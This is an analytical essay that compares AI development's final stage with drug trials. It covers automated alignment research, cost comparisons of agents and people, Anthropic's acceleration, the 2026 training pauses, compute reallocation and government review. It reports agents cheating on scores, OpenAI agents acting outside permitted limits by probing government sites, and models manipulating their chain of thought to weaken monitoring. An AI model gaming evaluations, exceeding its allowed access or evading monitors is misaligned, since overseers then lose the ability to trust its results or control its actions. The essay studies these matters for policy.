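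The researchers also applied methods that agents had found on small models to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked. This supports the idea that small tests can guide work on larger models, but only across a modest difference in size. Agents also spent a week working directly on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

The most ambitious test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the Opus model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% may be slightly too high, because Sonnet 5 had chosen the solution using the same audit.

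In this case, the agent could experiment on the large model itself, rather than predict its results from small models, because the changes took little training. Automated researchers can therefore repeat some parts of the last stage of AI development dozens of times, which drug researchers can't do once a drug is in Phase III.

Chen and colleagues doubt that every failure will be this easy to fix. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing a single fix could take many long runs. Other failures have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

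A high score may also be misleading. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that even honest agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research is hard to check. Anthropic's study avoided most of this difficulty because it used failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

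### Comparing agents and people by cost

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for comparing agents and people that includes the cost of experiments. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people do better than agents.

METR tried out this measure in the NanoGPT test mentioned in the previous section. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Its figure of $2,500 for a 1% improvement comes from these estimates, which imply that such an improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour.

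METR then let six models work on the problem for up to five days and $10,000 each, including chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5% and an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made an improvement of about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of the human labour needed for a 1% improvement. If it were $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400, and at $1,000 it would be only $120. The improvement is small, and its size is more certain than the horizons. The contest's maintainer would also have rejected some of the changes for being too closely fitted to the exact target, such as stopping training the moment the loss first reached it.

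Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips for all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. The agents relied much more on trial and error. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants, mostly by changing a few settings. This is affordable when a training run takes less than two minutes, but would be impossible with runs that cost millions of dollars.

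METR thinks its setup wasted compute and that a better one would make the agents cheaper to run, but probably not much more successful. Stronger models have come out since. The company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest with 18 models, including newer ones, for up to eight days each. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale or that developers would use them in real training. So even a model that did very well in the contest might add little to a final training run.

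METR's test also covers only agents working alone. A person using agents might do better than a person or agents alone, for instance by supplying the ideas and leaving the tuning to the agents. OpenAI's researchers work more like this, so the small gains on NanoGPT may understate how much AI helps at OpenAI. Agents still perform poorly on more open-ended research, where there is no single number to improve, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

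### Whether AI progress has sped up

If automation is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. They are, but the acceleration began before agents did much research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first came out in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress as much as a large increase in research labour might.

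The best evidence about automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The doubled pace of improvement they found (see the previous section) is for well-specified tasks.

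METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too large.

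The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of this acceleration is a guess, and METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This is the closest anyone has published to a control for compute. But Anthropic's compute didn't stay fixed, so METR's finding doesn't show how fast research would have gone without new chips.

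If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That speedup is too small to show whether compute will impose a low ceiling. In the previous section's table, ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1, which limits the speedup to 2, and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, which sets no limit. Nobody knows how much useful labour Anthropic's agents add, so a speedup of 1.7 is consistent with either value of ρ.

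This calculation also assumes that all progress came from research. Suppose instead that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from larger training runs, and that this half continued at the same rate. AI must then have made the other half about 2.4 times as fast, which is above the ceiling of 2 for a ρ of −1. But more chips for experiments would also raise the ceiling, so even a speedup of 2.4 wouldn't rule out a strong bottleneck.

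METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

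## Who can stop the last stage, and for how long

Part of the delay in drug trials comes from waiting for permission. In the United States, a company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, with its laboratory results and trial plan, before testing a new drug on people. Under Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, the trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. The trial also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people who check that it is ethical and can later withdraw their approval.

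If the FDA objects, it imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one already under way. It can do this if participants would face an unreasonable risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. In Phases II and III, it can also impose a hold if the trial's design is clearly too weak to meet its objectives. During a hold on a running trial, the company can't give the drug to new patients, and it has to take existing patients off it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

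The hold ends only when the FDA agrees that the company has solved the problem. The agency has 30 days to reply to a complete response, but the company may need much longer to prepare one, for instance if it must do new animal studies. Outsiders can't easily tell how common holds are or how long they last, because the FDA generally keeps an application confidential until the company discloses it.

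The company needs a further permission to sell the drug. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. In DiMasi and colleagues' data, the FDA's review of this evidence takes 16 months. Together with the first 30 days, the review accounts for about 17 of the 126 months from synthesis to approval, so instant decisions would make development only 1.16 times as fast. Collecting the evidence takes much longer than reviewing it. If the law didn't require this evidence, companies could sell many drugs after Phase II and save most of the 31 months between the start of Phase III and the application for approval.

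### The pauses of 2026

AI companies don't need a regulator's permission to start a training run in the United States, but two of them paused or delayed their own runs in 2026. Both said they wanted better security, monitoring and alignment before going further. OpenAI's decision came after its agents had acted outside their permitted limits.

In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but some work stopped for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on August 18, while researchers trained and tested smaller models to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. Many other jobs involving Astra, the company's most capable new model, also had to wait until staff had moved them to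 more secure systems.

OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). The public learned that training had resumed about three weeks later, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

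The September pause set OpenAI back more than 11 days, because the company didn't continue the run it had stopped. It planned to start a new one with more alignment training, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). After a hardware failure, a developer can go back to a recent checkpoint and lose very little. But if the developer suspects that training has taught the model unwanted behavior, the checkpoints may have it too. The compute lost depends on how far the run had got, which OpenAI hasn't published.

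On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay wasn't a response to a particular incident. Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

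Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". The delayed run can include any good ideas that researchers find while they wait, so the model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

These pauses were short compared with the years a drug spends in trials, and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) pointed out in August that the leading companies had no formal agreement to slow down. He also mentioned less flattering explanations for the pauses, such as a wish to control spending or a shortage of compute, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Whatever the reason, the main difference from a clinical hold is that a company that pauses voluntarily can resume as soon as it is no longer willing to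 accept the losses.

### Where the chips went

On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to high-security research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These three numbers are enough to work out how the chips were divided. Let *A* be the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and *O* the allocation to other models. Then

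0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* is about 2.9 times *A*. If Astra-class models had 100 units of compute, the week looked like this:

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Other | 293 | 343 | +50 |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

The restriction cut Astra's share of this compute from about 25% to 11%, but total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says researchers also reported finding other work for chips they could no longer use on restricted work. It concludes that debates about the pace of AI should consider where compute goes when new controls are introduced.

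A clinical hold has a very different effect. The company can't transfer patients from the halted trial to a trial of another drug, because they have a particular disease and agreed to take part in a particular study. The months of waiting are also lost, and if patients have to stop taking the drug, some of the data already collected may become less useful. The company can move its money and staff to other projects, but patients and time are what limit the last stage.

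In AI, the final training run uses the same chips as the earlier stages. If a company pauses a 120-day final run for 11 days and uses all of the run's chips for other work, it frees about 9% of the run's compute, enough for nine test runs each a hundredth of its size. If experiments are the main limit on the search for new ideas, as OpenAI's budget suggested, the pause may even speed up that search a little.

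However, the 2% doesn't measure how much the restriction set research back. OpenAI had presumably given Astra those chips because it thought that was their best use, so the work that replaced it was probably less valuable. Progress on Astra itself may have slowed considerably. The figures also cover only one week, one company and the reinforcement-learning jobs it analysed, and Astra's allocation had already fallen after restrictions in July.

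Those July restrictions show that reallocating chips to other models works less well when a restriction covers shared infrastructure rather than one class of models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with many new limits, which sharply reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning. A government that limited every large training run would leave companies with fewer alternatives, though they could still use their chips for small experiments or to serve customers.

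OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a potentially dangerous model in secure environments, and for that purpose it didn't matter if other models used more chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* instead treats the numbers as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a reasonable warning to anyone who hopes such limits will slow AI down.

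### Government review of new models

The US government began to review some models in 2026, but only with the developers' consent. On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

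Within days, OpenAI said it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The administration finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't made it public by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that could later regulate it, but such a request gives the government much less power than a clinical hold would.

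The timing also differs, since a drug company needs permission before beginning the last stage, whereas this review comes after the developer has trained the model. The review could delay a release by a month, but it couldn't prevent the developer from spending compute on a dangerous model or protect against what the model might do during training. If a company releases one large model a year, a 30-day delay would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. The company could still use the model internally and prepare the next one while it waits.

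At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but a few days before the signing Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs because of trust in institutions rather than verifiable evidence.

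Some states have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California have passed laws regulating frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

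*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law closer to drug regulation. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access. It would also limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors and tie the pace of development to the models' capabilities. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. These were only proposals in December 2026, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in what such a law would require of its competitors.

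Under one part of the plan, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on more capable models. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait itself, during which the model can still do safety research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

Such a wait would limit how often one generation of AI can help build the next. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most four generations a year, even if training and research took no time. The limit would be six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. Adding automated researchers couldn't shorten the wait. But the wait wouldn't limit how much better each generation is than the last, and the previous model could keep doing research during it.

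### Whether safety testing could become the slowest stage

Even if compute doesn't limit AI progress, the need to show that a model is safe might. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Developers have often checked a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki thinks this is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate that text and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing out their reasoning.

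Safety tests on small models are also poor evidence about more capable ones, so developers have to run the most informative tests on the large model. Those tests therefore come near the end of development, when delays are expensive.

Automation may also help less with safety than with capabilities. An automated researcher can try hundreds of ways to make training faster and measure each one. But if developers aren't sure they can trust their models, they can't rely on those models alone to certify the next one. People then have to check some of the evidence, and the number of qualified people grows slowly. By Amdahl's law, their checks would take up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the work sped up.

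Much safety work needs only software and chips. OpenAI's monitoring system checks models automatically and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use being monitored. If a company used all its compute to run models and monitor them, the models could do about 17% less work than they could without monitoring. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate new chips would make up for the loss in about eight weeks.

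Most safety tests can also run side by side. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model causes a serious failure in fewer than one in 10,000 week-long tasks. It would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. One copy of the model would take almost 600 years to complete them, but 30,000 copies would take a week. At a hypothetical price of $100 per copy per day, this would cost $21 million, far less than a large final training run.

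The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, so the problem is again predictive validity. Running thirty thousand unrealistic tests is no more useful than screening a huge number of compounds against the wrong protein. Some effects of AI also depend on people and take time to appear, such as how months of conversation with a chatbot affect its users. If regulators required evidence about these effects before release, AI developers would need to run something much more like a Phase III trial, with human participants and long follow-up.

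It is unclear how quickly safety research can improve the tests. Anthropic's agents reduced known alignment failures in days (see the previous section), but researchers already had a way to measure success in those cases. Pachocki also argues that companies may need smarter models to build defences against dangerous AI. If he is right, a long pause could delay some of the tools needed to end the pause.

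So far, safety work has delayed training by weeks or months. It could become the main limit if automation makes everything else much faster, because a 90-day wait takes up about a quarter of a yearly cycle but most of a four-month one. The delay could also last much longer than planned. A Phase III trial usually ends after a fixed period or number of events, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have said only that they will continue when they are confident enough.
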